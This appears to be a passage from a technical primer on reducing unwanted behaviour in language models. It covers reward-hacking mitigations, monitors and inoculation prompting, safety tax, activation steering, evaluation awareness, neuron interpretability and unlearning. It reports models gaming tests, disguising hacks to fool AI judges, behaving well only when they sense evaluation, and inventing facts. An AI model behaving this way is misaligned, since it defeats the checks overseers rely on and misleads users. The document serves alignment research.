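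The experiment compared penalties with screening, using a monitor that reads the finished program. Screening leaves flagged attempts out of the update, so the model learns nothing from them. Each method was run three times. The table compares the results with those of a model trained on the same problems without the flaw.

| Method | Hacking after training | Programming performance |
|---|---|---|
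| Penalty, perfect monitor | About 0% | Better than the comparison model |
| Screening, perfect monitor | 0.9% | Better than the comparison model |
| Penalty, AI judge | Mostly prevented | Clearly worse than with a perfect monitor |
| Screening, AI judge | Two of three runs learned to hack | Clearly worse than with a perfect monitor |
| Inoculation prompting (explained below) | From low to almost total, depending on the run | Worst with the prompt that prevented the most hacking |

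Screening was weaker because it does not discourage habits related to the hack. Some attempts solved the problem but also replaced the tests. These did not count as hacks, so they stayed in the training data and the habit of replacing tests grew. Screening can also fail when the monitor flags so many attempts that the few hacks it misses make up a large part of what remains. However, when the monitors were equally accurate, screening left programming performance about 2.3 percentage points higher than a penalty did.

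A penalty can fail even if the monitor is good. In this experiment, a passing program earned 3.5 points, an honest failure earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty for a flagged program was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of hacks, the average hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8. That is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, which is the usual result on hard problems. Raising the penalty to 4 would lower the average to −0.1, but it would also take more points from honest programs that the monitor wrongly flagged.

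In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the work with ten runs per method and twice as many training steps. In most runs, the model still learned to hack under a simple penalty. The model also learned to make its programs look legitimate to the judge. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a judge and 29% with one, and printouts of labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. An artificial monitor that made random mistakes worked better than a real one of similar accuracy, because its mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit.

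Stronger judges, more sensitive monitors and easier training problems all helped in some settings, but no method completely stopped hacking without some loss of performance. In one task, the model wrote short biographies and earned too much reward for detail, so it invented facts. The best judge stopped this, but the reference text supported only 32% of the claims in the resulting biographies, compared with 49% for a model trained with a sound reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) also found that a judge's penalty was only partly effective, as one small model still hacked in 31.6% of cases.

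*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* presents a method that needs no monitor. A language model makes predictions about every token it reads, including those in its prompt. The method penalizes the model if its predictions on the prompt drift from the original model's, but does not restrict changes to its response. Hacking stayed below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%, and accuracy was as good or better. This suggests that learning to hack partly involves a change in how the model interprets the task.

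### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting also depends on how the model interprets its task. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to write code that works only on the test case provided.

The instruction changes what the behaviour means. If the coding agent is rewarded for skipping tests that it was told to run honestly, it may learn that it is the kind of system that cheats. If the prompt asked it to skip them, it is just following instructions, so training is less likely to change how it behaves without the request. A prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tells the model that hacking is helpful because it will help developers find weak points in their tests. Wichers and colleagues suggest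 choosing the candidate prompt that best elicits the behaviour before training.

Researchers using this approach accept that the model will misbehave during training. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models had to solve arithmetic puzzles but could edit the file that checked their answers. When a prompt described this loophole, they exploited it almost every time, but they almost stopped once the researchers removed the prompt.

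The results in *Steering RL Training* were much less consistent. The most protective prompt described the exact loophole and reduced programming performance the most. Needing to describe the loophole limits the method's value, since a developer who knows about a flaw can usually fix it. Golechha and colleagues tested whether inoculation stops hacking from spreading into wider misalignment. Their prompt asking for hacks led to the most misalignment on average, but the rates were too low and uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

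The behaviour can also return when a prompt resembles the training instruction. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved well by default, but a prompt such as "You are evil" easily brought the misconduct back. Even "You write secure code" brought some of it back.

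Dubiński and colleagues found the same weakness in a model trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when the prompt used the answer format from the training data. When they trained it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying, it almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction, but did so nearly every time with it. In some runs, an instruction *never* to adopt unexpected characters had the same effect, so the wording of the instruction seems to matter as much as its meaning.

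Reinforcement learning may reduce this problem because the model trains on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. Misalignment under the original instruction fell from about 22% to 12% when they used the model's own answers instead of another model's. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B.

He and colleagues included inoculation in their test of the broad fault. It left 3.4% of answers misaligned, about the same as fine-tuning on safe answers, but the rate rose to 16.2% after further training on 18,000 insecure examples without the instruction. This is what the explanation above would predict, since the new examples came without an innocent reason for the insecure code.

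### Reasoning accuracy lost to safety training

The most widely measured loss of capability comes from training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines this "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if performance does not fall. The training targets the model's answers to harmful requests, so any loss in mathematics or science is a side effect.

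*Safety Tax* (2025) measured how much reasoning accuracy s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, lost after safety fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the SafeChain dataset reduced its average accuracy by 7.1%. Fine-tuning on another dataset, DirectRefusal, made the model safer but reduced accuracy by 30.9%. Two other models fine-tuned on DirectRefusal lost about 15% on difficult science questions.

Losses this large are avoidable. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compares three methods on models with 7 and 8 billion weights. SafeChain improved safety only a little, and R2D improved it a lot but consistently harmed reasoning. PreSafe trains the model to decide whether a request is safe before it starts to reason. It greatly improved safety and largely preserved accuracy on mathematics and science.

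Much of the loss in reasoning accuracy may come from the source of the training text. Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so fine-tuning on them also trains the model to reason in an unfamiliar way. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this by rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output. Fine-tuning on the rewritten examples maintained safety, and average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% higher than with the originals for the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% higher for another. The model lost more accuracy when the examples were further from its usual writing.

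On this account, reinforcement learning should do less damage than imitation because the model learns from text it wrote itself. The hint experiment on Qwen3-4B supports this only in part. PEARL kept slightly more accuracy than fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-5, but plain GRPO, which also used the model's own attempts, lost nearly half its accuracy.

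## Removing a concept from the model's internal activity

Developers can find how a network represents an unwanted idea and remove that representation from its activations. If they train a fault away instead, they do not choose which parts of the network change. Editing activations, like blocking specific words, can be applied to one request and not the next, but it does not depend on how the model phrases the idea.

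### Finding a concept's direction

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow, or vector. Two numbers give an arrow on a sheet of paper, and the same arithmetic works for the thousands of numbers used in large models. Most editing methods assume that each concept has its own direction, and that an activation extends further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present.

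A direction can involve several neurons, the units in a layer that each produce one number. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Each concept has a direction even though no single neuron has a meaning of its own. Combinations like these would let a network with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts.

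The usual way to find a concept's direction is to collect texts with and without the concept, record the activations at one layer, average each group, and subtract the "without" average from the "with" average. Suppose the coding agent's activations had only two numbers. They average (5, 6) when it is considering skipping its tests and (2, 2) when it is not. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

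The subtraction captures everything that differs between the two groups. If the agent mostly considers skipping tests in large projects, v will partly represent project size. Developers can reduce this problem by using pairs of texts that differ only in the concept.

### Steering and ablation

Steering adds a fixed amount of the direction to an activation h:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative α weakens it. Ablation removes whatever amount of the direction is present:

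h′ = h − (h·v)v.

The dot product, h·v, is the amount of v in the activation h. We calculate it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For h = (4, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8), it is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.8.

| Edit | Resulting activation | Amount of v |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 4.8 |
| Steering with α = −2 | (2.8, 1.4) | 2.8 |
| Ablation | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 |

Activations on the texts without the concept averaged (2, 2), which contains 2.8 of v. In this case, steering brings the activation to its ordinary level, while ablation pushes it well below that level. But the same steering would reduce an already ordinary activation from 2.8 to 0.8. A third option is to set the amount of v to 2.8 every time, which leaves ordinary activations nearly unchanged.

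A concept removed at one layer may return at a later one. Each layer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, so a later layer can add the concept back. Developers can repeat the removal at every layer, but backup components may still produce the same behaviour in another way.

### Directions that overlap

Editing one concept also changes any other concept whose direction overlaps with it. In the three-neuron example, "cat" is (1, 1, 0) and "chair" is (1, 0, 1). They share a neuron, so the angle between them is 60 degrees. Ablating "cat" changes "chair" to (0.5, −0.5, 1), which is 13% shorter and has a negative value for a neuron that "chair" did not use.

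If θ is the angle between the directions of the unwanted and useful concepts, ablation shrinks the useful concept's vector to sin θ of its original length, so it loses half its length at 30 degrees and none at 90. Steering changes the amount of the useful concept by α cos θ at every token, even in text unrelated to the unwanted concept.

The geometry suggests where to look for damage. For the coding agent, the idea of skipping tests probably overlaps with knowledge of which tests apply to which operating system, so a developer should check its work on test settings before unrelated skills such as writing poetry. The geometry does not determine how much capability the model loses, because later layers may or may not work well with a weakened concept.

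A direction may not have a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found one vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, depending on how strongly it is added. Hewitt also found two vectors that each steer towards their own task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. So a developer who has tested an edit with α = −2 can't assume that α = −4 does more of the same.

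Hewitt found these vectors by optimization rather than by averaging examples, so one could object that they are artificial. Hewitt replies that optimized vectors steer better than averaged ones, and that nobody has defined "natural" in a way that excludes them. The experiments show that such directions exist, but not how often a developer would find one by accident, because Hewitt searched for them deliberately. Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave simply, but recommends testing each edit rigorously instead of assuming that they all do.

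### Steering how a model reasons

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes vectors that can change how often a model backtracks, expresses uncertainty or tests an idea on examples while reasoning. The researchers applied each vector to 50 reasoning tasks they had not used to find it. In both of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models they steered, adding a vector made the corresponding behaviour more common and subtracting it made the behaviour less common.

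Reducing backtracking can save tokens, but it can also lower accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model's first approach is right on 80 of 100 problems. Backtracking then corrects 12 of the 20 errors and spoils 2 of the right answers, so the final score is 90. Removing backtracking would lower the score to 80. On problems where the first approach is nearly always right, removing it would reduce accuracy very little.

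Removing expressions of uncertainty also risks changing only the model's tone. A model that stops writing "I'm not sure" may be just as likely to be wrong, and its users would lose a warning.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) tested whether a backtracking vector works simply by making words such as "wait" more likely, which would make it little more than a mask. The researchers took a vector from a base model, which has not yet been trained to reason, and added it to the activations of the reasoning model built from that base model. This made the reasoning model backtrack more. They then calculated which words the vector would favour if it acted directly on the model's output, and backtracking words were not among them. Vectors from later layers did favour those words, but steered less effectively.

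This is good evidence that the vector affects something before the model chooses its words. The mask Yu and colleagues tested removed the words but left the checking in place, whereas subtracting a vector like this one could reduce the checking itself. But the direction existed before the model learned to reason, so the model may also use it for other things that ablation would disrupt.

### Hiding from a model that it is being tested

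Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is evaluating it. Developers want to suppress it so that evaluation results predict how the model will behave in real use. If the coding agent builds the missing component only when it suspects an evaluation, it will pass every check and then skip tests when it works for customers. The suppression needs to last only as long as the evaluation, so a modest loss of capability matters less than it would in a finished product.

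Anthropic tried this before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. During safety tests, the model had often written that the situation looked like a test. Researchers compared the model's activations on prompts that resembled tests with those on prompts that resembled real use, and used the differences as steering vectors. They then repeated some safety tests while subtracting these vectors from its activations.

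Misaligned behaviour became more common in some tests, which suggests that recognizing a test was one reason the model had behaved well. But even with the edit that had the largest effect, Sonnet 4.5 did better than its two predecessors on Anthropic's broad measures of misalignment. Anthropic considered the results complex and uncertain but broadly reassuring.

A large change to a model's internal activity can disrupt it whatever the direction, so Anthropic also steered with random directions for comparison. In an invented example, a model misbehaves in 1 of 100 test conversations without an edit, in 3 with a random direction and in 9 with the evaluation-awareness direction. Steering with the evaluation-awareness direction adds 8 cases, but general disruption could explain 2 of them, leaving 6 that depend on the direction itself.

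The direction of a real but unrelated concept, such as cookery, would be a stricter control than a random direction. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and any given concept's direction is typically about 1/64, so editing along a random direction barely affects any particular concept. Directions for real concepts overlap with each other much more.

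Prompts that look like safety tests often contain a temptation to do harm, while ordinary prompts rarely do. Even with a strict control, a vector made from the difference between them could partly represent danger or wrongdoing, and subtracting it might make the model less likely to recognise harm. Misbehaviour would then rise even if the test had never been the reason the model behaved well. To rule this out, the researchers would need realistic and artificial versions of the same temptation.

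They would also need to know whether the edit had removed the recognition or only the remarks about it. Anthropic has since developed a method that could help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system that translates an activation into a paragraph of English and back into an activation. If the original activation can be rebuilt from the paragraph, the paragraph probably captures part of what the activation represents, though it may also contain mistakes.

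Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that this method found signs that Claude recognized an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It found such signs in under 1% of real conversations whose users had agreed to let Anthropic train on them. Claude's own text revealed recognition far less often than the 26% rate. Counting remarks about tests before and after steering would therefore miss much of the recognition that the edit is supposed to remove.

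Such counts may be even less useful for more recent models, because a model that can solve problems without writing down its reasoning could presumably also notice a test without mentioning it. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, describes Mythos 5.2 as much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites this as a reason for Anthropic to put more work into monitors that read activations.

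### Editing activations only during training

Steering at run time affects every token the model processes, so any damage lasts as long as the steering does. A developer can instead edit activations only during fine-tuning, to keep the new training from teaching the model an unwanted trait.

One such method uses persona vectors, which Anthropic introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to make one. The developer describes a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter people. An automated process then produces responses with and without the trait, averages the activations for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. It does this at several layers and keeps the vector that steers the model most strongly.

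Subtracting the vector at run time suppresses the trait. Preventative steering instead adds the vector for the unwanted trait during training. Suppose the training examples are written in a flattering style that corresponds to 5 units of the vector, and the model normally produces 1. Ordinary training would change the weights until the model produced the other 4 units itself. If the developer adds those 4 units to the activations, the model already fits the style, so training does little to push its weights in that direction. When the developer stops adding the vector after training, the model returns to about 1 unit.

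Inoculation prompting works in much the same way, except that an instruction supplies the trait instead of a vector. The behaviour can then return when a later prompt resembles that instruction. Using a vector might avoid this problem because there is no instruction to resemble, but a customer could still bring the trait back by training the model again without the vector.

Casademunt and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2025 with concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the unwanted direction v from the activations throughout training. Because later layers receive no component along v, the model cannot improve its score by changing how much of v it produces. It has to fit the examples in some other way, ideally by learning the intended behavior. After training, the developer uses the model without the ablation.

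They tested this on three fine-tuning tasks, including insecure code like the examples He and colleagues used to create broad misalignment. With the same training examples, ablation cut misaligned answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. That is encouraging, but performance on the training task is weak evidence of how well the model keeps unrelated skills.

In Anthropic's experiments with persona vectors, subtracting a vector at run time could lower scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, especially when the steering was strong. Preventative steering, which is applied during training, caused little or no such loss. This is consistent with much of the damage coming from editing activations while the model is answering.

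Both training methods prevent a change that fine-tuning would otherwise cause, so neither would repair a coding agent that already skips its tests. The developer also has to identify the direction to add or ablate beforehand. Reinforcement learning would complicate both methods because the agent learns from its own attempts. Adding the direction for skipping tests would make the agent skip them more often, and training could then reward the skipping. Ablating the direction would leave the agent free to find another shortcut, such as emptying the tests.

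### Whether neurons have separate jobs

How precisely a developer can remove a concept depends partly on how the network stores it. Neurons are the most obvious units to edit, since they already exist and can be found without averaging activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The neuron therefore acts like a built-in steering vector that switches on in certain contexts. Deleting it directly removes only that contribution, though this can change what later components do.

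For years, most researchers doubted that neurons were useful units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting unrelated concepts share neurons. Deleting a shared neuron would then damage several unrelated abilities. Researchers instead trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activations into cleaner components.

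In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputed this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures of concepts are single concepts that branched out as the network learned. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A famous neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars turns out to detect V shapes.

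If Cammarata is right, deleting a neuron should mostly damage skills related to its main function. That would make the damage easier to predict. But a developer who deleted the "diy" neuron to stop a model from giving dangerous home-repair advice might also make it worse at giving safe advice.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. An earlier project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable, but thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not directly comparable. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern tools on a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% have one main meaning. Better tools therefore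 seem to explain much of the increase.

Other work supports part of the case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons can account for a model's activity with as few units as sparse autoencoders need. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how much weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations at each step raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

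This suggests that an edit could target a neuron only when it fires strongly and leave its weaker activity alone, though larger losses on a few kinds of task might not show in the average. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have one dominant role but some have several.

### One output with two uses

A neuron can be easy to interpret and still be hard to remove without side effects. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the word "John" more likely. It contributes both when the model names the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. A developer who deleted this neuron to make the model less useful to hackers might also make the model worse at answering questions about the Bible.

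On Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Shone and Dunlap judge neurons by both what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time about 1% of the time or less. This low figure does not guarantee a precise removal. The "John" neuron's two uses occur in different texts, so they are never counted as simultaneous, but deleting the neuron affects both.

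Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented something related to the fact. A developer can see which neurons contribute, but removing the fact may mean editing all of them. Each may also have other uses. An edit that acts only in certain contexts could preserve some of those uses, but the developer has to anticipate every context in which the unwanted fact might come up.

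Neurons are still useful for making edits and finding faults. In Part 2, Shone and Dunlap report that the vectors of individual neurons steer a model about as well as vectors from trained methods. They also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron before fine-tuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the fine-tuning had added. A developer could use such a comparison to choose which neurons to edit, then test whether removing them stops the fault and what else it changes.

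### From separate neurons to a whole plan

The coding agent's plan to skip its tests probably has no neuron of its own. Cammarata similarly says that "deception" is a useful starting label but probably covers many finer mechanisms, which researchers would have to discover by studying the network. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Cammarata suggests that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those around it. If so, researchers would need to map much of the network before they could edit deception precisely.

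Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that such a map would ever be complete enough to offer a guarantee. In his example, reported by the Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognizes pointed objects looks harmless, but combined with a neuron for socks it could form part of a plan to take over the world. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda finds Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron too loose and does not think the essay significantly changes the overall picture.

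Nanda's example resembles Soares's premise that harmless skills can combine into a harmful one. If a plan consists of such a combination, no individual neuron is a suitable target. Deleting the pointed-object neuron might stop this particular plan, but it would also make the model worse at recognizing scissors. Cammarata's percentages do not cover this problem because they apply to individual neurons.

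A much broader removal can do serious damage. Astral Codex Ten's *Anima, Bicameral* reports that Claude cannot reason through several steps without its "J-space", a part of its internal activity that Anthropic has compared to the global workspace some scientists associate with human consciousness. According to the same article, when researchers ablate an important concept, the model tends to develop it again somewhere harder to find. Unlike backup components, which compensate at once, the concept has to form anew, and this is a problem for anyone who continues to train the model after the ablation.

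Large interpretability teams have become less willing to wait for a complete explanation of how models work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anthropic's team has also shifted from trying to explain networks fully to work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses tools for this translation in its monitors, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

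Without a complete account of how the network works, a developer can show that an edit made the model skip tests less often and left its measured skills intact, but cannot show from the network's structure that no other mechanism for skipping remains. The developer would have to keep checking for other mechanisms, using monitors that read activations and new tasks in which skipping tests would still benefit the model.

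## Removing the knowledge or skill a step depends on

A developer can also remove the facts the coding agent's plan needs, such as the name of the skip function, without directly changing its reasoning. The developer can train these facts out of a finished model, keep them out of the training text, or confine them to one part of the network during training and then delete that part.

### Training a model to forget

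Most unlearning methods use two sets of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as the manual pages about the skip function. The retain set contains what it should keep, such as the rest of the manual. In the usual formulation, which Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, also follow, training looks for the weights θ that minimize

L(θ) = F(θ) + γR(θ).

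The forgetting term, F, is low when the model no longer performs well on the forget set. The retention term, R, is low when the model still behaves as it did before on the retain set. The developer chooses γ, the weight on the retention term.

The two terms conflict when both sets of text depend on the same weights. Suppose a single weight w starts at 1, forgetting is complete at w = 0, and performance on the retain set is best at w = 1. If F = w² and R = (w − 1)², the total F + γR is lowest at w = γ/(1 + γ). With γ = 1, w is 0.5, which is bad for both forgetting and retention. With γ = 9, w is 0.9, so the model keeps most of its usefulness but also most of the unwanted fact. If each set depended on its own weight, both terms could reach zero and γ would hardly matter.

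Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a common method, applies this objective to activations. Its forgetting term pushes activations on the forget set towards a random vector, and its retention term penalizes any change in activations on the retain set. Another possible forgetting term is gradient ascent, which He and colleagues tried against cheating.

### Facts that survive in the written reasoning

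A reasoning model can stop giving a fact in its answers and still write it in its reasoning. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, tested this with 200 fictional authors, so that they knew exactly where the model had learned each fact. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on questions about the authors and then tried to make it forget some of them. When they targeted 1% of the authors and trained the model to answer "I don't know" without training on its reasoning, forgetting scored 0.92 out of 1 in the answers but only 0.08 in the reasoning.

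One model seemed to have forgotten everything when it reasoned normally, but it still gave many of the facts when the researchers skipped its written reasoning by supplying an empty reasoning section. A developer who tests only one way of running the model can therefore overestimate how much it has forgotten.

Wang, Fan and colleagues found a similar gap with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. RMU lowered a model's accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing, but about a fifth of its reasoning still contained relevant information. Penalizing words such as "wait" barely changed that share.

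Their own method, R²MU, also pushes the model's activations on its reasoning about the forget set towards a random vector. A further retention term keeps the activations on worked mathematics solutions close to their original values. The table shows results for two models. The mathematics and science score is the average of two mathematics tests and one science test.

| Model and method | Reasoning that leaks | WMDP accuracy | Mathematics and science | MMLU |
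|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 72.5% | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| 8B, RMU | 19.7% | 30.7% | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| 8B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 1.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| 8B, R²MU | 1.0% | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |
| 14B, original | 86.5% | 75.7% | 65.7% | 73.4% |
| 14B, RMU | 31.2% | 30.6% | 48.9% | 68.2% |
| 14B, R²MU without the mathematics term | 0.8% | 31.0% | 16.9% | 68.2% |
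| 14B, R²MU | 0.0% | 30.7% | 63.0% | 68.4% |

Without the mathematics term, the smaller model solved no problems, although its MMLU score was about the same as with the term. A developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed the loss. With the term, reasoning scores almost fully recovered. But two of the three reasoning tests are in mathematics, the subject the term protects, so the recovery may be weaker elsewhere. MMLU fell by five to seven points with every method.

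The leak measure also has a weakness, which is that the judge counted irrelevant text as successful forgetting, so a model that wrote nonsense would pass. In *REDaCT*, Maccoby and Wang (2026) used R²MU to try to make a model forget some of the fictional authors, then asked it about them. On at least 95% of these questions, the model repeated meaningless fragments and never reached an answer, so its forgetting score was nearly perfect.

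Li, Chen and Ding (2026), in *CiPO*, got a very different result from R²MU on the same benchmark. They also found that the model Yoon and colleagues had released for these tests scored 0% on GSM8K before any unlearning, compared with 62% for the model it came from. Training on the fictional authors had already destroyed its arithmetic, so nobody could use it to measure how unlearning affects mathematical reasoning. Li, Chen and Ding trained a replacement that kept its mathematical ability and used it to compare methods. These are their results when the model had to forget 10% of the training examples.

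| Method | Forgetting in answers (0 to 1) | Forgetting in reasoning (0 to 1) | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.14 | 0.05 | 61.7% | 51.9% |
| Immediate refusal | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| Reasoning that ends in "I don't know" | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| R²MU | 0.51 | 0.57 | 56.6% | 48.7% |
| CiPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 58.8% | 51.2% |

Here R²MU preserved most of the model's arithmetic ability but removed only about half of what it should have. Maccoby and Wang got complete forgetting, but also a collapse. The two experiments scored forgetting differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but the results look like opposite ends of the trade-off that γ controls.

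CiPO replaces a fact with a false one instead of erasing it. The model first writes a false answer and a line of reasoning that leads to it. Training then makes this version more likely than what the model currently writes, and the researchers repeat the comparison as the model changes. The coding agent, for example, might learn a plausible but wrong name for the skip function. Its reasoning would stay fluent, but a user with a good reason to ask about the function would get a wrong answer, stated confidently.

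Maccoby and Wang leave the weights unchanged. While the model reasons, a small classifier checks each sentence for facts the model is meant to forget. When it first finds one, the software cuts the text and inserts a learned vector that leads the model to say it doesn't know. The model then gave a coherent refusal to every question about the authors it was meant to forget, and its score on other questions fell by no more than 0.016 from 0.787. It also kept the facts out of its answers to indirect questions. But this is closer to masking than to removal, because the facts are still in the network and anyone who runs the model without the classifier gets them back.

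### Leaving the facts out of the training text

One approach is to leave the relevant knowledge, such as text about the skip function, out of the training data so that it doesn't have to be removed later. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text that they had filtered to remove material related to biological threats.

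Their filter first searches each document for terms on a list that another language model compiled from about 24,000 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier then selects which of the rest to remove. The process took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The stricter one skipped the classifier and removed every document the list caught, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text in a shorter final stage. The other used the classifier in the final stage and removed about 5% of the text there.

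Both versions greatly reduced knowledge of the subject, and the researchers saw no decline on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. However, the general knowledge test left out biology, and losses are most likely in subjects close to the one removed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that removing biology articles from a small model's training text made the model worse at predicting text about medicine, chemistry and the environment.

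The main advantage of filtering is that further training does not easily undo it. The filtered models still had little knowledge of the subject after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. That is more than ten times what earlier methods applied after training could withstand, though O'Brien and colleagues call it a modest amount in absolute terms. Further training on unrelated encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted subjects.

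Filtering does not stop a model from using facts in its prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about the removed subject when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the passage, but no combination of defences resisted both further training and a supplied passage.

A filter also has to be accurate, which is expensive with hundreds of millions of documents to check. According to Shilov and colleagues, the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it should, but only 44% of those it flags belong to the unwanted subject. For the coding agent, the false alarms would probably include ordinary guides to setting up tests. A filter that flagged fewer documents would keep the guides but miss some pages about the skip function.

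### Giving the facts their own part of the network

Another approach keeps all the training text but controls where the network stores what it learns. During training, the gradient gives the direction and size of each weight's change after an example. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to block some of these changes depending on the example, so that the network learns a given subject mainly in a chosen region.

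Shilov and colleagues improved on this with selective gradient masking. They set aside a few attention heads and neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject and treat the training text in three ways:

- For text labelled as the unwanted subject, only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
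- For text without a clear label, all the weights can change as usual.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. If the coding agent's knowledge of the skip function was stored mostly in those weights, the agent would lose that knowledge and keep the rest. The developer could save a copy with the weights intact for programmers who need the function.

Unlabelled text about the unwanted subject mostly affects the reserved weights too. Once those weights hold some knowledge of the subject, the network tends to store more of it there. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the language to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.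 If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. This leak shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

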